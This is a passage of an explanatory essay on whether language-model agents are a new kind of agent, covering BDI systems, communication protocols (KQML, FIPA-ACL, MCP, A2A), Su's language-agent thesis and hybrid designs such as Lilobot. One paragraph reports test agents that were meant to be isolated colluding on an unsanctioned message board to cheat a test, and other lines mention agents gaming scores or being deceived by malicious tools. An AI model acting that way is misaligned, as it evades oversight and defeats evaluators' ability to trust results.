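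*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and closer example, "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and examples. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when it selects one. A set of skills is much like a BDI plan library, and people again have to write and maintain it. The difference is that the language model judges whether a skill fits the situation, whereas a BDI interpreter would test a formal precondition.

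*Agentic AI Frameworks* (Derouiche, Brahmi and Mazeni, 2025) compared memory support in eleven frameworks, largely from their official documentation. Nine supported short-term memory of the current task, and six supported long-term memory across sessions. A few could also store procedures that had worked before. This external store serves the same purpose as an older agent's set of beliefs, which matters because the model itself does not permanently retain new facts it is told. As with older agents, developers have to decide which facts to keep and what to do when a new fact contradicts an old one.

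The best evidence for this view comes from coordination. In the older Contract Net protocol, an agent with too much to do announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the first agent awards the work. A developer who uses language models may instead write a prompt telling several agents that they are a team of experts and should work together. Bădică and colleagues note that there is little experimental support for the idea that the agents will reliably cooperate. Botti mentions early experiments in which agents got stuck asking each other questions in a loop. He imagines a sales team of agents, in which one finds customers, another writes emails and a third schedules calls, and points out that this is a scheduling problem for which algorithms already exist.

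Agents in older systems also coordinated through shared objects, which researchers called artifacts. In an example from Bădică and colleagues, several agents edit a document that lets each of them lock a section while working on it. Language-model agents can coordinate by conversation instead. For example, one announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, and the others infer that they shouldn't. Unlike a lock, this depends on every agent reading the announcement and drawing the right conclusion.

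### A message in KQML or FIPA-ACL

Communication between agents shows both how much the new systems repeat earlier work and where they differ from it. Around 1990, a research agency of the US defence department launched a project on sharing knowledge between intelligent systems. According to Botti, its researchers concluded that agents need a formal notation for knowledge, a shared vocabulary, and a language for exchanging knowledge. Researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) for this exchange. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), later produced a more formal successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL).

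Both languages draw on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who observed that people perform actions by speaking. Bădică and colleagues give the example "The window is open", which may inform somebody, ask them to close it, or warn them about the cold. A human listener works out the intended meaning from the situation. In KQML and FIPA-ACL, the sender has to name the speech act in a separate part of the message called the performative, such as "ask" or "tell" in KQML.

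In the house with the sleeping visitor, the agent that monitors the living room might send this message to the agent that runs the heating. The example is invented and slightly simplified:

```
(request
  :sender      living-room-agent
  :receiver    heating-agent
  :content     (hold-temperature living-room 20)
  :ontology    house-heating
  :reply-with  message-17)
```

The first word is the speech act, which distinguishes the message from a report that the room is already at 20 degrees. The content names the action. The ontology is the shared vocabulary, in which programmers have defined what "hold-temperature" does and specified that 20 means degrees Celsius. The last line gives a label for the heating agent to quote in its reply.

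Software can process short messages like this quickly, and designers can analyse an exchange before running it. But the living-room agent cannot mention a guest if the ontology has no term for guests.

A language-model agent could instead write, "Ruth has fallen asleep on the sofa, so please don't let it get cold in there." Nobody has to define a vocabulary, and the message includes a reason that the heating agent can use. But the heating agent has to infer which room "there" is, how warm is warm enough, and when to stop. Bădică and colleagues warn that the same message can get different responses on different occasions, and that free text gives an attacker more places to hide malicious content. Botti considers improvised natural language fine for prototypes, but suggests that developers may rediscover the need for structured messages as systems become more complex.

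### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Developers have since standardised a good deal, including how agents connect to tools and data. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. ITmedia's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special") explains that without a standard, each pairing of a model and an outside service needs its own connecting software, so *n* models and *m* services need *n* × *m* connections. With a shared standard, each model and each service is adapted once, which takes roughly *n* + *m* adaptations. For ten models and a hundred services, that is about 110 instead of 1,000.

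An MCP server offers a list of tool descriptions. The harness fetches the list for the model and passes the model's tool calls to the server in the protocol's format. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. ITmedia reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly 500 million times a month, though this figure doesn't measure the number of users.

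The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its changes include a "stateless" core (Model Context Protocol Blog, 2026), meaning that the server no longer has to store session data and each request contains everything needed to answer it. If something must persist between requests, the server issues a reference that the agent sends back later. The application has to manage the information itself, whereas a shared artifact would have done this in the older systems.

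By default, the requesting software waits for a tool to finish. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an addition that lets the software check on a slow job, such as preparing a report, supply more information or cancel it. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list messaging for agents and agent identity among their priorities for future versions of MCP.

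Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, lets one agent ask another to do work. Xiong and colleagues explain that each agent publishes an Agent Card describing what it can do and how to interact with it. Another agent can give it a task, follow the task's progress and collect the results. The agent that does the work doesn't have to reveal its plans, tools or instructions. This suits companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems, but it makes failures harder to diagnose.

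| | KQML and FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Agent and agent | Agent and tool or data source | Agent and agent |
| What the standard fixes | Speech act and message fields | How to list tools, call them and return results | Agent Cards, task status and delivery of results |
| Where the meaning comes from | A formal vocabulary agreed in advance | Tool descriptions in ordinary language, plus rules for the form of each value | Descriptions on the card and the text of the request |
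| What the receiver must infer | Little, if both sides share the vocabulary | Little, but the model must choose the right tool and values | What the request means and when the work is good enough |

Suppose the host's personal assistant uses A2A to ask the house agent to keep Ruth comfortable tonight. The protocol covers finding the house agent, delivering the request and reporting that the task is complete. It leaves the meaning of "comfortable" to the two agents' models, which may interpret the word differently without either producing an error.

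Xiong and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem. An agent delegates a financial risk assessment to another agent and receives the answer "Low Risk". Neither protocol gives it a way to demand proof of which data the other agent analysed. The protocols also have no built-in way to undo partial database changes if the job stops halfway. Xiong and colleagues compare both protocols with earlier web service standards, which also had machine-readable descriptions and directories. They consider the comparison incomplete because those services did not pass invented facts to one another.

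Botti's suggestion has therefore come partly true. Developers returned to structured messages, published descriptions and ways of tracking tasks, but not to formal vocabularies, and they left the models to interpret most of the meaning. They may have had good reason, since few people were using FIPA's standards, and Bădică and colleagues themselves call them a failed attempt at standardisation.

Some newer protocols also do things that the older ones could not. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols and finds two that let agents negotiate the format of their messages while running. One of them, Agora, from researchers at Oxford, lets agents write a new format before they exchange any data, whereas FIPA agents needed an agreed vocabulary before they could start communicating.

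### What the view accepts as new

Botti accepts that some things have changed. A large pre-trained model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and produce the text or code to carry them out. He calls this a leap compared with a BDI agent limited to a fixed library of plans, and says that no system before deep learning did it reliably. He is also impressed by how quickly tools appear. Older development platforms such as JADE and JACK evolved very slowly, whereas dozens of frameworks for language-model agents had come out by 2025, many within a single year.

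He wants agent researchers to learn from this too, for example by giving a BDI agent a language model as its planner. Some have done so. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, whose beliefs and plans are written as sentences. A language model checks whether an agent's current beliefs imply the condition for using a plan. If no plan fits, a component trained by reinforcement learning chooses the action.

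### Is programmed behaviour the same as inferred behaviour?

Step 4 of the argument is the easiest to attack. A BDI agent follows plans that its designer wrote, whereas a language-model agent infers what to do from its instructions and training. This change affects much more than one component in the diagram, because the agent now also infers how to use tools from their descriptions and interprets requests that other agents write as sentences. Bădică and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the definition of an agent is undergoing an "implicit renegotiation" and that developers are building "a new kind of wheel", which is hard to reconcile with calling the terminology mere branding.

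Derouiche and colleagues go further and claim that modern agents "fundamentally differ" from BDI agents, but their comparison is unfair to the older systems. They describe traditional agents as focused on single, static goals, but Rao and Georgeff's agents chose among goals and dropped those they could no longer achieve. They also describe traditional agents' learning as based on rules or supervised training with limited updates, which leaves out systems such as Mozer's house.

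The best reply for the familiar-agents view also comes from Mozer's house, where the control system, ACHE, inferred the occupants' preferred brightness from their behaviour and was still an agent. Botti includes learning agents in his list of standard designs. If an agent could already learn its behaviour in the 1990s, inferred behaviour can't be what makes language-model agents a new kind of agent. NatBDI supports the same reply, since a designer can put a language model inside a BDI cycle and still have a BDI agent.

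This reply supports the classification better than the claim that earlier results carry over. Mozer chose the lights and heaters for which ACHE learned settings, while a language-model agent may combine its tools in ways its designer never considered. Some older results still apply despite that difference. A developer whose sales agents keep contacting the same customer can use Contract Net's bidding procedure, because it governs which agent does which job and doesn't depend on how each agent thinks. Rao and Georgeff hoped to verify an agent's behaviour mathematically, but this depended on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. To apply such a proof to a language-model agent, a developer would first have to build those structures around the model and make the agent act through them.

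## The view that language makes a new kind of agent

In Botti's diagram, a language model is one of many techniques that can fill the box between perceptions and actions. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, argues in *Language agents* (2023) that this technique changes the agent itself. He observes that the newer agents use language "as a vehicle for both thought and communication", which only humans had done before, and therefore calls them "language agents".

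Older agents already exchanged messages in KQML and FIPA-ACL, so communication alone would be weak support for this view. Su considers thought at least as important, and perhaps more distinctive. Earlier learning agents usually learned a direct mapping from perception to action, so any reasoning happened implicitly in their weights and depended heavily on the situations they had trained on. The house agent in the trace above first wrote that the living room might be empty or someone might be sitting still, and that sentence affected what it did next.

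Su compares the change to human evolution. A mouse can learn a maze and a pig can learn a video game, but people can also use language to consider what might have happened, record a passing thought and teach the next generation. In this comparison, a program trained to play one Atari game is like the mouse. The analogy explains why Su expects language to matter so much, but it is not evidence that a model's written reasoning serves the same function as human thought. He warns that many of the essay's opinions are speculative.

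Other researchers make the same distinction. In their conference tutorial *Language Agents*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2024) call the new agents "qualitatively different" from earlier generations. Shunyu Yao, one of the tutorial's presenters and the lead author of ReAct, describes them as a new category in a dissertation also called *Language Agents* (2024). Arunkumar and colleagues call them a "third paradigm", after symbolic agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

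Su disagrees with Botti less than this suggests. In *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, a 2024 talk, Su prefers to see a language agent as an agent that has gained a language model and still has all the old problems of perception, reasoning and planning. He rejects the idea that developers turn a language model into an agent by adding parts to it. He and Botti therefore agree that these systems are agents, but they disagree about whether language changes enough to justify a separate category.

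### Logical, neural and language agents

In a 2024 talk, Su compares three types of agent. Logical agents draw conclusions from formal statements, and neural agents learn a task by adjusting the weights of a neural network. The table puts his comparison in plainer words.

| | Logical agent | Neural agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An expert system that applies hand-written rules | A program trained to play an Atari game | An agent that finds, analyses and charts a person's sleep records |
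| Expressiveness: what it can represent | Low: only what its formal language can state | Medium: whatever a fairly small neural network can encode | High: almost anything, especially what people can put into words |
| Reasoning: how it reaches a conclusion | Logically valid steps that people can inspect, but rigid | Hidden in the weights, partly random, and rigid | Flexible steps in words, imprecise and only partly open to inspection |
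| Adaptivity: how well it copes with something new | Low: people must supply the knowledge | Medium: it learns from data, but needs a lot | High: it starts with general knowledge and can use language to adapt |

The air-traffic agents in OASIS would count as logical agents, limited to the manoeuvres in their plan library. A language agent might suggest others if its training data included text about aircraft. According to Yao's slides for *Language Agents*, rule-based agents require millions of lines of rules, learning-based agents require millions of training iterations, and both are hard to apply outside the setting they were built for.

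Two of the three rows show only differences of degree, from low to high, so the claim of a new kind of agent depends mostly on the row for reasoning. There, the language agent also loses the logical agent's guarantee that valid reasoning from true premises leads to a true conclusion. The house agent's unsupported conclusion about Ruth illustrates this loss. The comparison also omits reliability, which would favour the logical agent in situations its designers foresaw.

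The categories also overlap. A language model is a neural network, and developers now commonly train it by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, much as they trained the Atari player. Su expected this, and said in 2024 that imitating examples was unlikely to be enough and that agents would need trial and error. NatBDI puts a language model inside a BDI cycle. Su's distinction holds in these cases only if it concerns the medium in which an agent reasons, not how developers built it. He says something close to this, that an agent is a language agent because of its language ability, which may one day come from something other than a large language model.

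### General knowledge and working memory

Su begins his explanation of the new flexibility with memory. He treats the model's parameters, which are fixed in training, as its long-term memory. Training on a vast amount of text forces the model to compress that text, and Su believes this produces a compact representation of language and of much that people write about. The current input serves as working memory for the task.

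The model's parameters and its input both contribute to the decision about Ruth. The parameters can supply the knowledge that a 79-year-old who wakes in the dark in an unfamiliar room may trip, which is not in any sensor reading or note. The fact that someone has been pressing on the sofa pad since 20:50 has to come from the input. A neural agent trained only on this house would have to learn about the danger from examples, and a logical agent would need a rule for it.

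The researcher Lilian Weng had compared the input to short-term memory and an external database to long-term memory. Su prefers "working memory" for the input because the model also reasons over it, while short-term memory only holds information. He finds an external database unlike most human long-term memory, which is densely interconnected. He still thinks one could hold recent facts and the agent's past experiences, because nobody had a satisfactory way to change one fact in the model's parameters precisely.

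The two memories can also conflict. Su describes an experiment by his group in which models readily accepted outside information that contradicted what they had learned in training, if it was coherent and convincing. An agent needs some of this openness, or it would ignore its own sensors. But this openness also means that a malicious tool could easily deceive the agent.

Yao's 2025 essay *The Second Half* gives more credit to the knowledge acquired in training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to master the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand, but the same approach did not come close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao concludes that the missing ingredient was prior knowledge, which language training supplied.

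This matters for Su's thesis, because an agent could have the knowledge without reasoning in words. In ReAct's simulated household, the model completed many tasks using knowledge alone, without written thoughts, though it completed more with them. How much the thoughts themselves added remains disputed.

### From a database to a chart

Designers usually built earlier agents for one environment, often a simulated or simplified one. Su argues that a language agent can work across several environments that nobody has connected in advance. In his example, someone asks how their average weekly sleep has changed over the past six months. The agent might proceed like this:

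1. It writes a query in SQL, a language for databases, and retrieves the sleep records.
2. It writes and runs a short Python program to calculate an average for each week.
3. It uses the code tool again, or a spreadsheet, to draw the averages as a chart.

The database, the Python interpreter and the spreadsheet expect different commands and may return data in different formats. Previously, a programmer would have written the code that connected them. A fixed program could still answer this question, probably faster and at lower cost. The language agent has an advantage when the person asks a new question, such as whether they sleep worse after late meetings, which would require a calendar that the programmer never connected.

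The agent also has to work out what the data mean. Suppose the person sleeps seven hours every night but leaves their watch on the charger for two nights of one week, and the database records those nights as zero. A simple average gives five hours. The query, the calculation and the chart would all run without errors, but the chart would show a week of poor sleep that never happened. A programmer could make the same mistake, but would have to fix it only once.

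Su acknowledged in 2023 that agents were still "very unstable" at such work. They have improved since, but long jobs remain difficult. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports results from a benchmark of computer tasks such as preparing documents, working with databases and supporting customers. The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% when partial work counted. Agents had particular trouble with hidden or conflicting information and changing requirements. Clark expected scores to rise, as they had on an earlier benchmark. The partial score supports Su's claim that agents can do a good deal across different programs without custom connections, but a company might still pay for the connections because even the best configuration left most tasks unfinished.

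### The textual twin

All of this assumes that the model's words mean something. A model trained only on text has never seen or held an apple. Critics therefore object that its representation of an apple has no grounding, no link to actual apples, and so involves no true understanding. Su used to hold a similar view. He now favours what he calls the textual twin world theory, which runs roughly as follows:

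1. From text, a model can learn that an apple is a round fruit, usually with red, green or yellow skin and crisp, juicy flesh, and that it belongs to the genus *Malus*.
2. It can also learn about the concepts in that description, for example that red is a colour in the visible spectrum.
3. Those concepts connect to others, and the connections together may narrow down what "apple" can mean.
4. The resulting network, the textual twin, may have largely the same structure as the physical world, perhaps because people's experience of that world produced the text.
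5. The model may therefore understand "apple" without ever seeing one.

The argument is plausible for many concepts, since people also learn about electrons and medieval taxes mostly from words. But people first learn some words by seeing and touching things, and the model learns no words that way.

A shared structure also doesn't always determine what a word refers to. In an exact mirror image of our world, people would use "left" for the side we call right. Their libraries would contain the same sentences as ours, including "most people are right-handed." A model trained on those sentences could reason correctly about left and right, yet nothing in the text would determine which physical side either word meant. Few concepts have such a mirror partner, and a single labelled photograph would resolve the ambiguity. The example counts against the strongest form of the theory, in which text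 is always enough, but Su claims only that text may be enough for most concepts that people consciously hold.

Su concedes that text may never teach some practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. He also concedes that physical grounding might make learning more efficient, possibly by orders of magnitude, because a robot can act and see what follows, while a text-trained model has only other people's accounts. But he argues that grounding could make learning much easier without being necessary for it.

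Su describes grounding in the practical sense as turning a request into a plan that has the intended effect in a particular environment. In the house, the model must match "the lamp by the sofa" to, say, device 14. General training text does not contain that information, however thoroughly it covers lamps.

His group met the same problem on computer screens, where general knowledge was not enough to locate a button reliably. The group trained a separate model, UGround, on screenshots to turn descriptions such as "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt" into screen positions. This largely solved the problem, and most of the agents' remaining errors came from planning.

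### Tools that change things

The agent in the sleep example only reads records, so its worst likely mistake is a misleading chart. Su separates read-only tools from tools with side effects, which change something outside the agent. An error with a read-only tool puts false or irrelevant information into the model's input, which may or may not affect later steps, but an error with a side-effect tool can do harm immediately. In his example, an agent mishears a colleague's name, "Sara", as "Satya" and sends a meeting invitation to the company's chief executive.

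In 2023 most research systems avoided the problem by limiting agents to read-only tools or by confining other tools to a test environment. Su did not think any existing method was robust enough without human involvement. He pointed to an assistant in Microsoft Outlook that asked the user to confirm every action with a side effect, but he recognised that constant confirmation becomes a burden. Asking the host before dimming each lamp would defeat the purpose of the house agent. Since the agent can undo a dimmed lamp, a designer might require confirmation only for actions it can't undo, such as sending an invitation that the chief executive then reads.

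Su's group later used the model to predict an action's effect before taking it. In one task, its WebDreamer system had to buy the cheapest 512-gigabyte disk in an online shop. For each possible click, the model described in words the page that would probably appear, and sometimes the page after that. The system scored these predicted outcomes before choosing a click. On a benchmark of web tasks, this was more accurate than choosing each click without looking ahead, and more efficient than trying the alternatives on the real site. The method comes close to the thinking about possible futures that Su attributes to human language, but it can prevent mistakes only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

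### What Su claims now

Su still considers language agents a new evolutionary stage, but he has changed the basis of the claim and what he expects from it. In his 2026 talk *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, he bases it on multimodal models, whose shared representation of text, images and other input also supports reasoning and communication. The textual twin therefore matters less, because a model trained on photographs of apples doesn't have to rely on descriptions of them.

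Su has become more doubtful that general knowledge lets an agent work well anywhere. *Computer Use* (2025) describes every website and application as a "micro-world" with its own rules. For example, GitHub's "issues" are roughly Jira's "tickets", and some shops take payment before a customer creates an account while others require the account first. Many of these rules change, and much of the know-how for working with them is unwritten. Su thinks it implausible that one model could capture them all, and favours a system of several parts that adapt. A language agent may still connect unfamiliar programs without custom code, but on this view it will not do so dependably until it has learned how each one works.

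The 2026 talk develops this into a distinction between intelligence and expertise. Intelligence is the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the information supplied, and Su thinks the leading models have plenty of it. Expertise is reliable competence built up in a particular setting. An experienced assistant scheduling a meeting knows when everyone is free, whose priorities matter and which rules can be bent. "The world's smartest novice" is Su's term for a model that becomes more intelligent without learning on the job.

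This considerably narrows the "high" rating for adaptivity that he gave language agents in 2024. They adapt well to a new problem when someone supplies the relevant information, but they retain little from one job to the next. Some older agents retained more. Mozer's ACHE had no general knowledge of people, but it kept what it learned about its occupants. A language-model agent needs stored notes or further training to do the same, and Su expects it to need both.

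Su has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. He runs NeoCognition, which raised $40 million to build agents that learn on the job, according to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*. He describes the gap between coding and everyday computer work as a modern form of Moravec's paradox, the old observation that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a small child's perception and movement. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers choose to work on. Su's simpler explanation, which does not depend on the paradox, is that code is already written in symbols and often comes with tests that show whether an agent has succeeded, while a company's unwritten habits come with neither.

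## The view that today's systems still lack parts of an agent

Botti and Su both count a language model with tools and a loop as an agent, but some multi-agent researchers think this is too generous. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many groups of language-model agents lack characteristics of a multi-agent system, such as autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the 1995 list of an agent's properties, is one of the paper's co-authors. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) also object that the single agent has no explicit goals or commitments and that its messages have no fixed meanings, so its behaviour may look purposeful but nobody can guarantee it.

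Both papers argue for a position, and neither reports an experiment. La Malfa and colleagues do support theirs with three surveys of the literature.

### Cooperation that a designer arranges

La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models are reactive, because they respond to changes in their input, and proactive, because they can split a task into parts and start on them. They doubt that the models have social ability, which would involve working out what other agents want, negotiating with them and enlisting their help when needed. Developers train most models individually to answer a user's request, then use a prompt to give each one a role in a team. In their conference slides, La Malfa and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as "often scripted or orchestrated".

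The models in some of these teams barely interact. If a developer runs five copies of a model on the same question and takes the majority answer, the result may be more accurate, but no copy responds to any other. When models do interact, their exchanges can break down. In Camel, where two models prompt each other, the models sometimes swapped roles, repeated useless instructions or exchanged messages endlessly. La Malfa and colleagues also cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in such systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

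Designers scripted much of the cooperation in older systems too. In OASIS, a shared agent set the landing order for all the aircraft, and Contract Net fixed the bidding procedure in advance. The 1995 definition requires only that an agent interact with others, so requiring that social ability come from training is a stricter standard than the older agents had to meet. Large companies' agent frameworks mostly rely on a central orchestrator or a fixed workflow, which is probably enough for dividing up routine work. The criticism is stronger when somebody claims that a group of agents negotiates or forms a society.

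There is also strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without a developer arranging it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that they used it to help each other cheat on the test. But the agents wanted much the same thing, so this does not show that they could bargain with agents whose goals conflicted with theirs, or cooperate dependably on work assigned to them.

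### Environments made for language models

Multi-agent researchers traditionally describe an environment without assuming much about the agents that will use it. Developers of language-model agents often describe the whole environment in text, which excludes agents that can't interpret language. In the house, if the need to keep the living room warm is recorded only in a conversation between two agents, an ordinary heating controller can't use that record, though it could use a stored target temperature.

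To see how common such environments are, La Malfa and colleagues reviewed 112 papers published between 2023 and April 2025, drawn from the benchmark and evaluation category of a public reading list. They classified each environment by how much the agents can observe, how predictable it is, how its successive states depend on one another, whether it changes in steps or continuously, and how far agents can alter it. Where a paper gave enough information, most environments were deterministic, changed in steps and gave each agent only a partial view. The vast majority used text.

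The survey covers research benchmarks up to spring 2025, not products, and many current models also accept images. It still supports the narrower point that researchers had mostly tested groups of these agents in simple worlds.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that no environment containing language models can be fully deterministic, because a model may respond differently to the same input even with random sampling turned off. This argument conflates the agent with its environment. A lamp that always dims to 20% on command is predictable, even if the model sends the command erratically. The argument works better from the position of a second agent, whose environment includes the first. The model's inconsistency also matters for safety, since a designer cannot assume that it will follow an emergency procedure every time.

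### Agents that work at the same time

When one agent produces data for another at irregular intervals, a new batch may arrive before the second agent has finished processing the last. Older multi-agent systems had standard solutions, such as storing the new batch or asking the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues observe that language-model agents usually avoid the problem by taking turns, or by working in parallel without affecting each other. Taking turns could be dangerous in the house, because if Ruth falls during a long discussion of the heating, the signal from the sofa pad may have to wait until the agents finish.

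La Malfa and colleagues found 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents, which act without waiting for a shared turn. They compare this with a list of more than 1,400 articles on language-model agents, but they don't describe checking all of them, so the resulting share of under 2% is not a reliable estimate of how rare such work is. They also point out that AutoGen, an influential framework, supports asynchronous calls only if the developer defines one for every action and event.

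The software has improved since then. The Tasks extension to MCP, for example, helps an agent waiting for a slow tool, but it does not determine what happens when two agents try to change the same thing at once.

La Malfa and colleagues largely agree with Botti on communication. They would use structured messages for routine exchanges, as FIPA-ACL did, and keep natural language for errors and for working out how to communicate.

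### When a group does something unexpected

A behaviour, such as the flocking of birds, is emergent if a group shows it but its members would not show it alone. Researchers have reported many examples among language-model agents. In one simulated society, researchers nudged a single agent and others then behaved in complex ways. In another, researchers let agents run for a long time in the video game Minecraft and reported milestones towards an AI civilisation.

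La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour and found that only a few define a clear way to measure it. Most describe whatever the researchers found most striking. This makes it hard to tell whether interaction between agents produced the behaviour or a capable model would have produced it anyway.

Suppose ten agents in a simulated village all decide to hold a market on Saturday. They may have agreed on this in conversation, but if they all run on the same model, each may have chosen Saturday independently because village markets in the model's training text often fall on that day. A researcher could rerun the simulation with communication switched off and count how many agents still choose Saturday. Without such a comparison, their shared choice is weak evidence of coordination.

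One proposal is to define emergence by reference to the agents' objectives. If agents told to maximise productivity cheat the scoring, their behaviour still relates to the objective they were given. If they begin to pursue some other objective, researchers should record that separately as a different kind of emergence. Defenders of the descriptive studies reply that biologists and economists also begin by observing. This is a fair defence of exploratory work, but it doesn't justify claims that agents coordinated or planned.

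### Asking when a guest arrives

Dignum and Dignum give an example in which a misunderstood message would be embarrassing. Somebody wants to avoid a guest who is coming to their university tomorrow, so their personal agent asks the host's agent when the guest will arrive. The person wants the host's agent to answer only if it already has the information. They don't want it to ask the guest, and certainly not to tell the guest who wants to know.

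A conventional system can distinguish these two requests by giving them different message types. In a simplified notation with invented names, they might be:

```
(tell-if-known
  :sender    colleague-agent
  :receiver  host-agent
  :content   (arrival-time guest))

(find-out
  :sender    colleague-agent
  :receiver  host-agent
  :content   (arrival-time guest))
```

When the host's agent receives `tell-if-known`, it searches its beliefs for the arrival time and sends the time if it finds it. Otherwise, it replies "unknown" and stops. When the agent receives `find-out`, it adopts the goal of learning the time and looks in its plan library for a way to do so, which may include writing to the guest. A programmer can confirm from the code that `tell-if-known` never leads to a message to the guest.

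A language-model agent might instead ask, "Do you know when the guest arrives tomorrow?" People often use that question to mean "please find out", so the host's agent could reasonably contact the guest. The sender could add, "Only tell me if you already know, and don't ask the guest." A capable model would probably comply, but nobody could prove in advance that it would by reading its weights.

The formal version still requires somebody to foresee the problem. If the user tells their assistant to find out when the guest is coming, the assistant may send `find-out`, and the guest will learn who asked even though every component works as specified. The message types guarantee how the receiving agent handles a request, but not that the request matches what the user wanted.

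### What explicit goals and commitments add

Dignum and Dignum make the same argument about goals, using an agent that books flights. If the agent holds its goal explicitly, a designer can define when it should give up. It might try every direct and indirect flight within a certain corridor and then stop, so it would never send somebody from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. Without such a definition, an agent may substitute something else for what it was asked to do. In another of their examples, an agent that can't get an appointment with the intended person makes one with somebody else who is free.

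Commitments matter when agents depend on each other. Suppose one agent books the flight for a trip and another books the hotel. If the only available return flight is a day later than planned, the hotel agent must extend the stay or, if the hotel is full, find another, and somebody must tell the traveller. With an explicit record of who relies on which dates, the flight agent can see whom to notify. If the agents coordinate only through free conversation, the hotel agent will learn of the change only if the flight agent mentions it.

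Dignum and Dignum think an agent's past success gives little assurance that it will act sensibly next time. An agent might book sensible flights to one conference and then, for the next, choose a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. They consider a wrong action worse in some ways than no action, since other agents may build on it before anyone notices, and somebody must then work out what to undo. A conventional agent with no suitable action would ask the user.

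This gives conventional agents too much credit. When Ruth fell, the rule-based house did not request help, because one of its rules matched the readings.

### A conventional agent that checks the result

Dignum and Dignum concede that traditional agents were controllable but limited, because people had to add all the intelligence by hand. They propose to start with a conventional agent and use a language model for particular parts, such as the practical details of a complicated action. The conventional agent would check that the model had achieved the expected result. Applied to the flight, this might work as follows:

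1. The conventional agent stores the goal: arrive before the first session, leave after the last one and stay within the budget.
2. It asks the language model to find a flight. The model reads the airlines' pages and deals with their different forms.
3. The model returns a proposed booking in a fixed format, before paying for it.
4. The conventional agent compares the times and price with the goal. It rejects the cheap flight on the last morning.
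5. It asks for another proposal or, after a set number of attempts, drops the goal and tells the user why.

The designer can guarantee that the agent never approves a proposal whose stated departure is too early. But if the model misreads the airline's page and writes 18:00 for a flight at 08:00, the proposal will pass the check. A safer check would take the time from the airline's booking record.

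The method also needs a goal that software can test, and Ruth's comfort is not one. The designer could specify a temperature and a brightness instead, but this would bring back some of the guesswork in the original sofa rules.

### A virtual child for training counsellors

Few such hybrids exist. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language-model calls to the conventional agent toolkit ASTRA, cites a survey that found little work on this kind of integration. Researchers have built and tested one hybrid, Lilobot, which simulates a child who has been bullied at school. Trainee counsellors for a child helpline practise by chatting with it.

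The original Lilobot is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. If a trainee writes, "How does that make you feel?", the program matches the message to one of its listed intents, asking about feelings. It then strengthens the simulated child's belief that the trainee can be trusted and picks one of four prepared replies. If it doesn't recognise a message, it gives a reply based on the child's current desire, such as "I want you to call my school." Trainees found that it handled complex sentences poorly, and they wanted more varied replies.

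In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) kept the BDI program and added a language model in three places. The first component identifies the trainee's intent, using the closest matches from over 2,000 labelled examples. The second writes the child's reply, guided by the child's current goal and the four prepared replies. The third, called the bypass, writes a reply when no listed intent fits.

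The researchers first tested the parts separately. In 12 messages containing 14 intents, the language model identified all 14, the rule-based version 12 and the median human coder 13. The coders then rated replies without knowing their source, giving the model's replies an average of 6.30 out of 7 and human-written replies 6.28. The coders agreed poorly with each other and gave mostly high scores, so the ratings could have missed a real difference in quality.

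In the main experiment, 37 people from an online recruitment platform played the counsellor with both versions, in random order. They found the hybrid more believable and had a more positive attitude towards it. The evidence that it was more engaging was weaker, with a probability of about 85% and an interval that included the possibility of no effect. The hypotheses did not cover learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the hybrid trains counsellors better.

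Lilobot only partly follows the Dignums' proposal. The BDI program holds the child's goals and the language model handles the wording, but the model's reply goes to the trainee without a final check. The bypass departs further from the proposal. In the design Al Owayyed and colleagues describe, the program updates the child's beliefs when it recognises an intent. If a trainee says something kind in a way that matches no intent, the child may answer warmly while its recorded trust stays the same. Without the bypass, though, the child would go back to asking for a call to the school.

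That trade-off is old. Bădică and colleagues say that the main obstacle to wider use of older knowledge-based systems was the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the largely manual work of collecting and encoding what experts know. A hybrid still requires this work for every part that the designer keeps explicit.

### Promises written in ordinary language

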